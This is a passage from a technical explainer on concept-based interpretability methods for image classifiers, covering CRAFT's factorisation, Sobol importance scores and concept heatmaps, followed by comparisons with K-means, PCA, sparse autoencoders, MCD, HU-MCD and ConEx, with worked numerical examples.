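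$$\min_{u \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert a - u W^{T} \rVert^2.$$

This is called non-negative least squares. If a new picture has activations (4, 3, 2), the answer is two units of blade and one of trunk, because 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2).

Most pictures do not fit exactly. For activations of (2, 0, 0), the best non-negative fit is 0.8 units of blade and no trunk, which gives (1.6, 0.8, 0). Ordinary least squares would come slightly closer with 5/6 of a unit of blade and −1/6 of a unit of trunk, but a negative amount of tree trunk has no sensible meaning, so CRAFT allows only non-negative amounts.

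### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

The choice of layer affects which concepts the factorisation can find. Near the output, a classifier has to separate the classes, so it tends to give similar activations to all pictures of the same class, and distinct features of that class gradually merge. For example, two crops showing different parts of a parachute might both have activations (3, 0) in a late layer, so no factorisation of that layer could separate them. In an earlier layer, they might have (2, 0) and (0, 2).

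CRAFT therefore lets the analyst split a concept that is hard to understand. The software selects the crops with the most of concept $j$,

$$C_j = \{ X_i : U_{ij} > \lambda_j \},$$

where $X_i$ is crop $i$ and $\lambda_j$ is the 90th percentile of the amounts of that concept. These are the top 10% of the crops. The software passes them through the network again, stops at an earlier layer, and factorises the new activations. The resulting concept vectors represent sub-concepts, and the analyst can split these in the same way. This recursion gives the method the "R" in its name.

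The analyst still decides which concepts need splitting and when to stop. The number of crops also falls quickly. Of the 2,700 rabbit crops, 270 would remain for the first split and 27 for the next.

CRP's graph for "animal on branch" also broke a concept into parts, by following relevance in a single photo from one channel to the channels that feed it. CRAFT instead looks for patterns that the selected crops share in the earlier layer. Its factorisation does not trace the connections between the two layers, so a sub-concept can be common among these crops without contributing to the later concept.

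### Scoring concepts with the total Sobol index

CRAFT scores a concept's importance to the class separately from how much of the concept is in a crop, because the model may represent tree trunks clearly and hardly use them to recognise a chain saw. TCAV's score uses derivatives of the logit. Fel and colleagues considered these derivatives too noisy, especially in layers far from the output, so they took their score from sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs cause a system's output to vary.

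For each of the $k$ concepts, CRAFT draws a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. It multiplies the concept's amount by this number, so 0 removes the concept, 0.5 halves it and 1 leaves it unchanged. It then rebuilds the activations and runs the later part of the network, $g$, to get a new logit:

$$Y = g\big( (U \odot M) \, W^{T} \big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each amount is multiplied by its own random number. After many repetitions, the logit has a certain variance. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of this variance that involves the concept:

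$$S_i^{T} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}} \big[ \mathrm{Var}_{M_i} ( Y \mid M_{\sim i} ) \big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

$M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance of the logit when only $M_i$ varies and these numbers stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the other concepts. An index of 0 means that changing the concept's amount never affected the logit.

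Suppose the logit for one photo is $3M_1 + M_2$, where $M_1$ belongs to the blade and $M_2$ to the trunk. Each is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/12. Multiplying $M_1$ by 3 multiplies its variance by 9, so the blade contributes 9/12 and the trunk 1/12. The total variance is 10/12, and the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The blade's index is therefore nine times the trunk's, although removing the blade would lower the logit by only three times as much as removing the trunk.

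The index also has no sign. If the logit were $3M_1 - M_2$, the trunk would count as evidence against the class, but its index would still be 0.1.

A first-order Sobol index includes only the variance that a concept causes by itself, averaged over the other concepts. The total index also includes the variance from the concept's interactions with others. For example, if the logit is $M_1 M_2$, each concept has an effect only when the other is present, and the total index of each includes the variance from this interaction.

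| Logit | Blade: first-order | Blade: total | Trunk: first-order | Trunk: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3M_1 + M_2$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $M_1 M_2$ | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

In the second row, the first-order indices add up to 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 comes from the combination. Both total indices include this 0.14, so they add up to 1.14. Total Sobol indices are therefore not shares of a total, unlike CRP's relevance scores, which divide up the logit.

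Fel, Cadène and colleagues had already applied these indices to regions of an image in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021). They point out that covering one eye of a face may barely change a prediction, while covering the eye and the mouth together may change it a lot. A method that covers one region at a time would underrate both. CRAFT applies the same reasoning to concepts.

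The software estimates the index from pairs of random masks, where a mask is a full set of the numbers $M_1, \dots, M_k$. It computes the logit $Y_n$ for the first mask of pair $n$. It then replaces only the entry for concept $i$ with the one from the second mask and computes the logit $Y_n^{(i)}$ again. With $N$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat{S}_i^{T} = \frac{\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big( Y_n - Y_n^{(i)} \big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

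The formula works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance. The masks come from a sequence that covers the range of possible values evenly, so fewer are needed than with purely random draws. With 10 concepts and the software's default of 32 pairs, one picture takes 32 × (10 + 2) = 384 runs. Each run uses only the part of the network after the chosen layer, so it takes little computation if that layer is near the output.

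### Locating a concept in a picture

The amounts in $u$ show that a photo contains a blade, but not where it is. A gradient heatmap could mark the place by showing which pixels would change the blade's amount if they changed slightly. The chain rule splits this calculation into two steps:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial u}{\partial a} \, \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

The second factor is an ordinary gradient through the first part of the network. The first is harder to compute because $u$ has no simple formula and must be found by searching for the best non-negative fit.

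One shortcut is the pseudo-inverse, a matrix that gives the ordinary least-squares answer directly, but it doesn't enforce the rule that amounts can't be negative. For the picture with activations (2, 0, 0), it gives −1/6 of a unit of trunk, an amount that would change with any of the three channels. The resulting heatmap could mark pixels for a trunk that CRAFT did not find in the photo. With non-negative least squares, the amount of trunk is zero and stays at zero under small changes to the activations, so the trunk heatmap should be blank.

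Fel and colleagues instead use implicit differentiation. Although the solution has no simple formula, it must satisfy certain conditions:

$$(uW^{T} - a)W - \bar{u} = 0, \qquad \bar{u} \odot u = 0, \qquad u \ge 0, \qquad \bar{u} \ge 0.$$

The extra variable $\bar{u}$ has one entry per concept, which measures how fast the fitting error would fall if that concept's amount could drop below zero. The second condition requires that, for each concept, either the amount or its entry in $\bar{u}$ is zero. In the example, $u$ is (0.8, 0) and $\bar{u}$ is (0, 0.8). The blade has a positive amount, so its entry in $\bar{u}$ is zero. The trunk's amount stays at zero because only a negative amount would improve the fit.

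If the activations change slightly, $u$ and $\bar{u}$ must change in such a way that the conditions still hold. Writing the two equations together as $F\big((u, \bar{u}), a\big) = 0$ and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial (u, \bar{u})}{\partial a} = - (\partial_1 F)^{-1} \, \partial_2 F,$$

where $\partial_1 F$ is the derivative with respect to $(u, \bar{u})$ and $\partial_2 F$ the derivative with respect to $a$.

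| Method | Amount of blade | Its derivatives for the three channels | Amount of trunk | Its derivatives for the three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.83 | 0.42, 0.17, −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.08, 0.17, 0.42 |
| Implicit differentiation | 0.80 | 0.40, 0.20, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The calculation needs only the final solution, so the software does not have to trace back through every step of the search. It does need $\bar{u}$, which scikit-learn's implementation of NMF does not return, so Fel and colleagues wrote their own solver. It starts from scikit-learn's solution to save time, and it avoids forming the inverse matrix explicitly because that would take too much computation.

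With these derivatives, an analyst can use any gradient-based heatmap method on a single concept. Methods that cover parts of the picture also work, without the derivatives. The software covers a region, solves the least-squares problem again, and records how much the amount of the concept falls.

A CRAFT heatmap marks the pixels that led the network to detect a concept, even if the concept hardly affects the class, whereas a CRP heatmap distributes the concept's share of the logit over the pixels. The user therefore has to combine the CRAFT heatmap with the concept's Sobol index to judge whether the marked area mattered.

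By default, Xplique, a software library that includes CRAFT, displays only the values above the 90th percentile of a concept heatmap. The coloured area therefore shows where the concept is strongest, but its size is a poor measure of how much of the concept the photo contains.

### The "chain saw" explanation

The six-concept "chain saw" explanation combines the results of all the steps above. Fel and colleagues produced it by applying CRAFT to a ResNet50V2, using pictures from the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

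| Part of the display | How CRAFT obtains it | What it tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Example snippets | the crops with the largest amounts of the concept in $U$ | what the concept may be |
| Global scores | total Sobol indices for the pictures of the class | how strongly the concept affects the class's logit |
| Concept heatmaps | Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, applied to the concept's amount | where the concept is in one photo |

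Xplique can also compute the Sobol indices for a single photo. This matters when a photo differs from the rest of the class, such as one of a chain saw on a workbench with nobody near it.

Only two of the six concepts, the engine and the saw blade, are parts of a chain saw. The others, such as the jeans and the vegetation, come from the settings where people use and photograph chain saws, so the network may do worse on a chain saw in a shop window. The explanation alone cannot establish this. The index has no sign, so it does not show whether jeans raise or lower the logit, although the training pictures make it far more likely that they raise it. A developer could check by removing the jeans concept from the activations and seeing whether the logit rises or falls.

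Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT for this class on a ResNet50 with random weights. The top three concepts then grouped the crops mainly by colour rather than by objects such as blades or heads. The original concepts therefore depend on what the network learned, not only on similarities between the pictures. This comparison relies on looking at crops from one class, so it rules out a gross failure but gives little evidence of how accurate the concepts are.

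In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) applied CRAFT to a ResNet50 that classifies railway signals by colour. For red and orange signals, the top concepts were on the signal light. For white signals, the top concept appeared to be a distortion along the edges of the pictures, which has nothing to do with the signal. Ordinary heatmaps had already raised doubts about this class, and the snippets suggested what the network was responding to at the edge.

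Fel also found concepts that contributed to several logits but were not the most important for any signal. He calls these support concepts and suspects that the most important regions can obscure them in ordinary heatmaps. One could test the white-signal finding directly by trimming the edges of the pictures and checking whether the network still recognises the signals.

### Limits of the design

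NMF requires activations of zero or above. Networks that replace negative values with zero meet this condition, but the main layers of many transformers produce negative activations. For these models, an analyst has to find a suitable layer or use a different factorisation.

CRAFT also needs enough pictures of the class, and the instructions that Fel and colleagues published with their code recommend at least 500. ImageNet classes easily meet this, but there might not be enough pictures of a rare disease or an unusual machine defect. With few pictures, the factorisation may treat a detail of one or two scenes as a concept of the whole class.

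The analyst sets the number of concepts in advance. Fel and colleagues used 25, Poeta used 10, and the default in Xplique is 20. Too few concepts force different features to share a vector, while a longer list takes more work to interpret. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tried 5 to 50 concepts with a modified version of the method. On two large datasets, their faithfulness scores rose sharply up to 25 concepts and then levelled off. This supports 25 as a starting point, though a class with very varied pictures may need more. The analyst also chooses the crop size, and a crop much smaller than a feature cannot show all of it.

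The factorisation also ignores the classifier, so the rebuilt activations can give a very different prediction from the original ones. For example, CRAFT rebuilds the picture with activations (2, 0, 0) as (1.6, 0.8, 0). If the rest of the network gives the first channel a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −5, the logit falls from 2 to −2.4.

Bhusal and colleagues measured this effect on pictures that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When they replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. For a class like this, the Sobol indices describe a version of the model that misclassifies most of the pictures. For "English springer", the predicted class didn't change, but the probabilities shifted noticeably.

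Their own method, FACE, adds a penalty for such shifts:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert A - U W^{T} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big( g(A) \,\Vert\, g(UW^{T}) \big).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities from the reconstruction differ from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the same test, FACE kept all the predictions correct. For pictures of rabbits, FACE ranked the fur on the body as the top concept, whereas CRAFT ranked the head first.

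The average improvement depends on the network. On ImageNet, the divergence fell only from 0.240 to 0.220 for ResNet-34, but from 0.400 to 0.221 for the smaller MobileNetV2. The 40% figure for trains is therefore worse than is typical for CRAFT. An analyst can check for the problem by running the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network before trusting the scores. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find FACE's concepts as easy to understand, and they say FACE cannot be applied directly to vision transformers.

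Both methods also produce separate concepts for each class. Xplique runs a new factorisation for every class, so "fur" for rabbits and "fur" for foxes are different vectors, even if the network uses the same channels for both. With 25 concepts per class, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would yield 25,000 concepts, many of them near-duplicates. This makes it hard to explain why the model chose one class over another, because each class is scored on different concepts.

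## How else can a model's activations be split into concepts?

CRAFT finds concepts by factorising a layer's activations. Other methods group similar activations, look for perpendicular directions, or train a small extra network. Fel and colleagues showed in 2023 that all of these methods solve the same equation under different constraints. Some newer methods let one concept span several directions. Others take a list of named concepts from a language model and search for them in the classifier.

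### One equation with different constraints

As in CRAFT, the activations form a table $A$ with one row per picture, crop or segment and one column per channel. Each method looks for a table $U$ with the amount of each concept and a table $V$ whose columns are the concept vectors:

$$\min_{U,\,V} \; \lVert A - U V^{T} \rVert_F^2.$$

Without an added constraint, this equation has infinitely many equally good solutions, because one can mix the concept vectors and adjust the amounts to compensate. The kind of concepts a method finds therefore depends on the constraint it uses.

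| Method | Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | each row of $U$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | every segment belongs to one concept |
| Principal component analysis, PCA (an option in ICE) | $V^{T}V = I$ | the concept vectors are perpendicular |
| NMF (CRAFT, and also ICE) | $U \ge 0$, $V \ge 0$ | concepts can only add to each other |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes $U$, with at most $K$ non-zero entries per row | each picture uses only a few concepts |

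ACE (2019) cuts the pictures of a class into segments at several scales, resizes each segment to the network's input size and fills the area around it with an average colour. It then clusters the segments' activations with k-means and uses each cluster's centre as a concept vector. ACE discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those with segments from only one picture, and scores the rest with TCAV. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) object that resizing hides a segment's original size and can distort its proportions. They add that the segmentation does not depend on the classifier, so the segments may not be meaningful to the model.

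ICE (2021) factorises the activations at every position of the feature maps instead of using segments, so the amounts in $U$ already show where in the picture a concept is. ConceptSHAP, another successor to ACE, learns concept vectors for all classes together and penalises vectors that resemble each other. It also introduced a completeness score, which measures how well one can recover the classifier's predictions from the concept amounts alone.

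By default, CRP treats every channel as its own concept, which is a trivial case of the same equation, with $U = A$, $V = I$ and zero error. CRP does not fit anything, so the list of concepts is the same in every run. However, the list is long, with 2,048 concepts in the last layer of a ResNet50, and one visual feature may be spread over many of them.

### What each constraint gains and loses

The three crops from the CRAFT example show how much the constraint matters. The blade crop has activations (2, 1, 0), the trunk crop has (0, 1, 2), and the crop with both has (2, 2, 2). NMF and PCA can both reproduce them exactly with two concepts. K-means with two clusters has to group two of the crops together. Grouping the combined crop with either the blade crop or the trunk crop gives the same, smallest error. If K-means groups it with the blade crop, it describes both by their average, (2, 1.5,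 1), and the result doesn't show that one of them contains a trunk.

K-means has the advantage that every reconstruction is the average of real activations, so it stays close to values that the network produces. PCA can produce negative activations in a layer where the network never does. It also finds directions in which the pictures differ, so it can miss a concept that they all share, such as the head when every picture of a dog shows it.

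Fel and colleagues compared the three constraints on activations from the second-to-last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. To test stability, they extracted concepts several times from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the most similar concept vectors, and measured how much the vectors in each pair differed. Lower numbers are better for both the error and this instability.

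| | Reconstruction error: EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | Instability: EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| K-means | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

PCA has the lowest error, as a theorem guarantees, but its concepts change most from one subset to the next. K-means is the most stable but has the highest error. NMF's error is within 0.03 of PCA's on every network, and its instability is less than half of PCA's, so Fel and colleagues chose it for the rest of their work. NMF also leaves 44% to 68% of the amounts at zero, whereas PCA leaves none.

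All the reconstruction errors are large, where 0 would be perfect. The choice of constraint changes how the loss is distributed, but a short list of concepts always leaves out much of what is in the layer.

Fel and colleagues also repeated the comparison at four depths of ResNet50, and the results generally favoured the last layer. This conflicts with the reason for CRAFT's recursion, which is that distinct features of a class merge near the output. An analyst who wants a close reconstruction should therefore start with the last layer, but may need an earlier one to separate two features.

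### Two exact answers for the same activations

Even with its constraint, NMF need not have a single best answer. Suppose that two photos have activations (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4). The blade and trunk vectors from before reproduce both exactly:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.
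$$

But one can also use the photos themselves as the concepts:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

All entries are non-negative and the error is zero in both cases, so the equation gives no reason to prefer either one, but they lead to different explanations. Suppose the logit is the activation of the first channel, which is 4 for one photo and 2 for the other. If the concepts are blade and trunk, the blade accounts for both logits and the trunk for neither. If the concepts are the photos themselves, both matter, and you can't tell from the scores that the trunk is irrelevant.

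More varied data can settle the question. Reconstructing a crop that shows only the blade, with activations (2, 1, 0), from the two photos would take two thirds of the first minus one third of the second, and NMF does not allow negative amounts. Once the data include one crop with only the blade and one with only the trunk, the activation vectors of these crops are the only exact solution with two concepts, apart from their order and scale. This is another reason to use small crops, as CRAFT does. But no choice of crops can separate two features that always appear together.

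In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have several solutions. They report low variance between runs, but stress that they have no formal guarantee of uniqueness, and suggest extra sparsity constraints as a possible improvement. Low variance helps a user reproduce an explanation, but other, equally accurate solutions could still exist that the algorithm never reaches.

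### Sparse autoencoders and the problem of repeat runs

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for the best amounts with a small trained network. The encoder multiplies the activations $a$ by a table of weights $E$, adds constants $b$ and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$u = \sigma(aE + b), \qquad a \approx u V^{T}.$$

The versions differ mainly in how they produce the zeros. The original, or vanilla, version penalizes large amounts during training. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $K$ largest amounts, and a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps only those above a learned threshold.

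A sparse autoencoder usually has more concepts than the layer has channels. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) typically used five times as many, so a layer with 768 channels had 3,840 concepts. They trained on all 1.28 million ImageNet pictures, which for DINOv2, a vision transformer, meant more than 250 million patches in each of 50 passes through the data. Sparse autoencoders can learn from such a dataset in small batches, which K-means, PCA and NMF normally can't. A sparse autoencoder trained this way also has one set of concepts for all classes, whereas CRAFT has a separate set for each class.

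The weakness is that a second run can give different concepts. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They paired the most similar concept vectors from different runs and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so higher values are better, unlike in the 2023 comparison. The table shows their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the activations that the method reproduces.

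| Method | $R^2$ | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla sparse autoencoder | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU sparse autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, variants of NMF that accept negative activations, are much more stable than the ordinary autoencoders but reproduce far less of the activations. Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the concepts reappear in a repeat run and the rest are new. The average would be the same if every concept had shifted somewhat, so a user cannot tell from it which concepts to trust. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had a similarity of only 0.58 to its closest match in another.

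Their remedy comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method from 1994. An ordinary autoencoder can place a concept vector anywhere in activation space, even in a direction that no picture produces. In an archetypal autoencoder, each concept vector must be a weighted average of real activations:

$$V^{T} = BA, \qquad B \ge 0, \quad \text{each row of } B \text{ adds up to } 1.$$

With hundreds of millions of activations, the table $B$ would be too large to train. Fel and colleagues therefore use K-means to reduce the data to 32,000 representative points $C$ and learn weights for those. Because these points no longer include the most extreme activations, the relaxed version also lets each concept move a short distance away from the averages:

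$$V^{T} = BC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda \rVert^2 \le \delta.$$

The relaxed version combines the accuracy of a TopK autoencoder with the stability of the NMF variants. The two photos from the previous example also show the limit of this approach. Every weighted average of (4, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 4) lies on the line between them, but the blade vector (2, 1, 0) does not. The archetypal constraint therefore allows only one exact solution with two concepts, in which the concepts are the photos themselves. This is less useful than the solution that includes the blade vector. A stable method gives the same concepts each time, but whether they match the separate features depends on the data.

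Fel and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets of artificial pictures, each picture a collage of four objects, such as different gems. They gave each method the same number of concepts as there were kinds of object, then checked whether each object's presence could be predicted from the amount of a single concept. With DINOv2, accuracy was 95% for the archetypal autoencoder, 83% for Semi-NMF and 81% for the TopK autoencoder. This is good evidence that the constraint can help separate features as well as stabilise them. Natural photos are harder, because nobody knows the right number of concepts and many features occur together.

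On natural photos, the relaxed version found concepts that few people would think to look for. One responded to the shadows of dogs, another to barbers but not their clients, and a third to the edges of petals.

### Concepts as planes and larger subspaces

All these methods represent each concept by a single direction, which may be too narrow for a feature with several forms. If short fur and long fur produce different mixtures of channels, such a method has to represent fur by one of the two directions, by their average, or as two separate concepts. MCD instead represents a concept by a subspace, such as the plane that contains both directions.

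Vielhaben and colleagues find the subspaces with sparse subspace clustering, which approximates the activation vector at each position of the layer by a combination of a few others. Vectors in the same plane can be combined to produce each other, even when they point in quite different directions, so the algorithm puts vectors that help produce each other in the same group. PCA then finds the main directions within each group, and a rule of thumb determines how many to keep, so one concept may be a line and another a plane.

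Whatever the concepts do not cover goes into a remainder, the subspace perpendicular to all of them. MCD can then split any activation vector $\phi$ into one part per concept and one for the remainder, in exactly one way. In the last layer of many networks, the logit is the product of the averaged activations and a vector of class weights $w$, plus a constant $b$. The same split therefore applies to the logit:

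$$\phi \cdot w + b = \sum_{l} \phi^{l} \cdot w + b.$$

The number $\phi^{l} \cdot w$ is the relevance score of concept $l$, and all the scores and the constant add up to the logit.

For example, a layer might have four channels, with "fur" as the plane spanned by channels 1 and 2 and "eye" as the direction (0, 1, 1, 0). A photo has activations (3, 2, 1, 1) in this layer, and the class weights for "dog" are (1, 0.5, 1, −1), with no constant term.

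| | Part of the activations | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 3.5 |
| Eye | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 |
| Remainder | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −1 |
| Total | (3, 2, 1, 1) | 4 |

The scores would add up to 4 for any choice of concepts, because the remainder absorbs what is missing. The sum alone is therefore no evidence of good concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues also measure how much of the class weights the concepts cover:

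$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2},$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ in the remainder. In the example, $|w|^2$ is 3.25 and $|w^{\perp}|^2$ is 1, so $\eta$ is 0.69. ConceptSHAP's completeness score depends on the accuracy of predictions, whereas this one comes directly from the model's own weights.

For a photo of a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues added concepts until $\eta$ reached 0.5. Judging by their prototypes, the concepts were windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most to the logit, and only the remainder, which mainly covered the background, had a negative score. At $\eta = 0.5$, half of the squared length of the class weights still lies outside the named concepts, so a user should check the remainder's score before trusting the list.

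MCD reaches a given $\eta$ with fewer concepts than methods that represent each concept as a single direction, partly because a plane counts as one concept but covers two dimensions. When Vielhaben and colleagues forced the subspaces to be perpendicular, a single concept tended to cover the whole object, making it hardly more informative than an ordinary heatmap.

The method's main restriction is that it can compute relevance scores only for a layer followed entirely by linear steps, usually the last one, though it can measure the amounts of the concepts in any layer.

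### Segments from another model

MCD's concepts appear in the picture as coarse blocks, because each position in the last layer corresponds to a large square of pixels. The blocks often cut across objects, which makes the concepts hard to recognise. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* introduces a variant, HU-MCD, that starts from recognisable pieces of the picture.

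HU-MCD runs SAM (Segment Anything Model), a general-purpose segmentation network, on 400 pictures of a class and keeps the finest set of segments that each cover at least 1% of the picture. The average number of segments per picture determines the number of concepts, so the analyst does not have to choose it. HU-MCD then groups the segments' activations into subspaces and scores them as MCD does.

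Like ACE, this approach has to feed an irregular piece into a network that takes a full rectangle. HU-MCD sends the segment's mask through the network along with the picture and discards activations that depend only on the area outside the mask, rather than painting that area a fixed colour. The existing version of this technique fills a border around the segment with averages of nearby pixels, which could turn a neatly cut-out tyre into a uniform patch. HU-MCD therefore starts masking after the first convolutional layer, so that layer still receives a narrow band around the segment. It also shrinks the mask slightly for segments that cover more than a quarter of the picture, because the outline of a large background segment could reveal the shape of the object in front of it.

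In a study with 41 people, participants recognised HU-MCD's concepts more easily than those of MCD or ACE. One of HU-MCD's concepts for the class "tailed frog" showed human hands, a likely false cue that presumably arose because people often hold the frogs in the photos.

Vielhaben and colleagues' objection to ACE also applies to HU-MCD. SAM divides the image along boundaries that people consider natural, regardless of how the classifier processes the image. If the classifier relies on a texture that extends over an object and its surroundings, no single segment will isolate that texture. HU-MCD still groups segments by their activations, so it can discover an unexpected concept as long as the concept fits inside a segment.

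### Names from a language model

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts by asking GPT-4o for visual features of each class, such as floppy ears, a black nose, wavy fur and a friendly expression for "golden retriever". GroundedSAM, a model that finds image regions from a text description, then searches the pictures of the class for each feature.

Elisha and colleagues kept a feature only if GroundedSAM found it in at least 15% of the class's pictures and it met a minimum of 20% for coverage of the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, or fewer than four per class on average. For each one, ConEx computes the average activations of 100 segments that show the concept and subtracts the average of 100 segments that show other concepts:

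$$v_k = \mu_k^{+} - \mu_k^{-}.$$

This gives a concept vector like TCAV's, but no analyst has to collect the examples. To locate the concept in a photo, ConEx compares the vector with the activations at each position and combines the result with an LRP heatmap for the class. It then scores the concept by blanking out its region and measuring the relative fall in the class probability. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.25.

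Every ConEx concept has a name, so users do not have to guess one from snippets. ConEx also did better than ACE and MCD when people had to match concepts to pictures.

But the list of names comes from a language model's description of the object, and the classifier may use other features. A description of a shovel would probably not include the dirt or the ski pants that CRAFT found. Even if it did, the coverage rule favours features on the object itself, so it could drop cues from the background, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

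Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of false correlations, and they consider it a strength that their explanations exclude such correlations. But if a model does rely on a false correlation, an explanation that excludes it would be wrong. Vielhaben and colleagues had already warned more generally that favoring understandable concepts in an explanation can make a model look more interpretable than it is.

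When Elisha and colleagues raised both of ConEx's filter thresholds to 40%, the filter removed most of the concepts and the explanations became less faithful, probably because some of the removed concepts were useful. ConEx also has no counterpart to MCD's remainder, so it doesn't show how much the named concepts leave out. It is therefore better suited to checking whether a model uses the expected features than to finding unexpected ones. A developer who suspects a hidden fault should also run a method that extracts concepts from the activations.

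### Negative activations in transformers

NMF cannot represent the negative activations that are common in transformers, because its concepts and amounts must be non-negative. If a picture has activations (−1, 2), the closest NMF can get is (0, 2), which loses the information in the −1. Fel and colleagues therefore left standard NMF out of their comparison on vision transformers. Semi-NMF solves the problem by allowing negative entries in the concept vectors but not in the amounts. It still adds concepts together, but their contributions to a channel can partly cancel.

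The other methods accept negative activations, though some of them run into different problems.

| Method | Negative activations | Other limits in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | yes | needs special relevance rules for attention |
| CRAFT, and ICE with NMF | no | needs a non-negative layer or another factorisation |
| K-means, PCA | yes | none from the factorisation itself |
| Sparse autoencoders | yes | repeat runs differ unless the concepts are constrained |
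| MCD | yes | relevance scores need a linear final step |
| HU-MCD | yes | its masking works only in convolutional networks |
| ConEx | yes | global explanations only, without concept heatmaps |

Vielhaben and colleagues applied MCD to Swin, a vision transformer that averages its patches before the final linear step. Many other vision transformers base the prediction on one extra token that collects information from all the patches. MCD can find concepts in these models too, but its formula for splitting the logit does not apply to individual patches.

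For transformers, ConEx runs the whole image through the model and averages the middle-layer activations of the patches that overlap a segment. This avoids the disturbance that blanking out patches would cause. But attention has already mixed information between patches by that layer, so a vector for "beak" may also contain information about the branch behind the bird.

### Comparing discovered concepts with human ones

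The methods in this section either discover concepts or begin with a human vocabulary. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, propose a way to compare the two. They note that both sparse autoencoders and concept bottleneck models use a set of concept vectors with amounts that cannot be negative. All the activations that such a set can produce form a cone:

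$$\mathcal{C} = \{ u_1 v_1 + \dots + u_k v_k : u_i \ge 0 \}.$$

For example, the cone of blade (2, 1, 0) and trunk (0, 1, 2) contains (4, 3, 2) but not (2, 0, 0). Rocchi and colleagues place ACE, ICE and CRAFT in the same scheme, but the scheme does not fit the PCA version of ICE, where amounts can be negative.

If a human-specified concept vector lies inside the cone of a sparse autoencoder, some mixture of the autoencoder's concepts reproduces it. Rocchi and colleagues look for the mixture that best matches each human vector, with a penalty for using many concepts. They define coverage as the share of the human vectors' squared length that these mixtures recover. They do not expect a perfect match, since an autoencoder should also find features that nobody labelled.

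As a check, trained autoencoders were compared with untrained ones with random weights. The table gives the results for TopK autoencoders on ImageNet. Here, $R^2$ measures how well the amounts of all the discovered concepts together predict the amounts of the human concepts.

| Network | Coverage: trained | Coverage: random | $R^2$: trained | $R^2$: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
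| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

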